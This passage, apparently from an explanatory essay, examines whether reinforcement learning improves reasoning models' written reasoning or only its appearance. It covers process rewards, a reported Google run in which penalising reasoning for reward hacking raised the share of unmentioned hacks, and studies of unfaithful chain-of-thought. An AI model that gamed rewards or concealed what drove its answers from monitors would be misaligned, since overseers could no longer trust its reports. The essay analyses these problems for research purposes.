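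The odds of a blind guess don't explain the difference in reasoning either. A random choice is right one time in four on the logic puzzles and one time in a thousand on the AIME, yet the logic model's reasoning looks better. By the formula for shortcuts, a shortcut matters if it succeeds more often than the model's average attempt. Wang and colleagues designed their puzzles to leave no such shortcut. The words are meaningless, the order is random, and each false statement differs from a provable one by a single missing or altered fact or rule. The model solved 34% of the puzzles before training, so guessing, at 25%, was worse than its average attempt from the start. On a competition problem, however, a remembered answer or a lucky pattern can succeed every time.

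The subject matters because it determines which steps the answer depends on. In a logic puzzle, a model almost always has to get most of the intermediate claims right to find the provable statement. In chess it can recognise a strong move and attach any win rate to it, and in medicine it can recognise a disease and still give a false reason for excluding another. Errors in the win rate or the reason don't lower the reward. This would also explain why the arithmetic stayed correct on the school problems. I find this the most convincing explanation, but nobody has tested it by varying one factor at a time. The studies also differ in model size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

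### What happens when the text earns the reward

If the answer reward ignores some of the steps, one remedy is to reward the steps as well. Kim and colleagues could do this with a program, but most reasoning is too varied for that, so a learned process reward model scores the steps instead. Ye and colleagues warn against using its scores directly as a reward. The reward model learns from solutions collected beforehand, but during training the solver starts to write different kinds of solutions and can earn high scores for steps that the reward model misjudges.

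The method uses process scores only to decide which attempts the solver should learn from. It keeps the right answers with the highest scores, and one version also selects the wrong answers with the lowest scores. In a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right answers. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the right answers removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter is only somewhat better than chance. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed. The rubric scores of Mang and colleagues have a similar weakness, since 17.6% of the solutions with full marks were false positives.

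During a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward by a shortcut the developers didn't intend) to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

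If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to about 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, discussion of the model's hacks remained about as frequent as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was a single small run and no production model came from it.

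### Whether the written steps produced the answer

When a model uses a hack and doesn't mention it, its written reasoning is unfaithful. The same is true of the solver in the pencil problem, which remembers the answer 4 and then writes "price times number". A process reward gives that solver full marks, and training with such a reward could in principle teach a model to write good derivations for answers it found in some other way.

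Final-answer accuracy can help show whether the reasoning itself improved or only the way it was written. The rubric reward raised the model's accuracy on AIME problems from 57.9% to 83.9%. Better explanations of the same answers wouldn't raise accuracy, so at least part of the improvement in reasoning was probably real. In the chess study, rewarding the claims made the analysis far more accurate but raised final-answer accuracy only from 53.4% to 53.6% in one model and from 54.1% to 54.5% in the other. The models may have chosen their moves in much the same way as before and learned to describe them better.

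Kim and colleagues' figures also give a minimum estimate of unfaithful reasoning. On the school problems, 76.0% of answers were right after training on answers, but only 62.1% matched the conclusion of the model's own reasoning. So at least 13.9% of all answers, or 18% of the right ones, were right but didn't match that conclusion. For the Llama model in chess, the same calculation gives at least 42% of the correctly chosen moves. Some mismatches may be formatting failures. But this method also can't detect when a model reaches an answer one way and writes a different argument that leads to the same answer.

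To catch some of the cases where a model's reasoning omits what decided its answer, researchers can plant the cause themselves. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so both usually left it out. The researchers also trained models in six environments that rewarded a planted shortcut. The models learned to use the shortcut almost every time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

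Other tests give much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) planted no cues. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Some models argued for "yes" both times, or for "no" both times, and adjusted the facts to fit. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model looks very unfaithful in Anthropic's study, which counted only cases where an outside cue had changed the answer, whereas most of the paired questions gave the model no reason to depart from its written reasoning.
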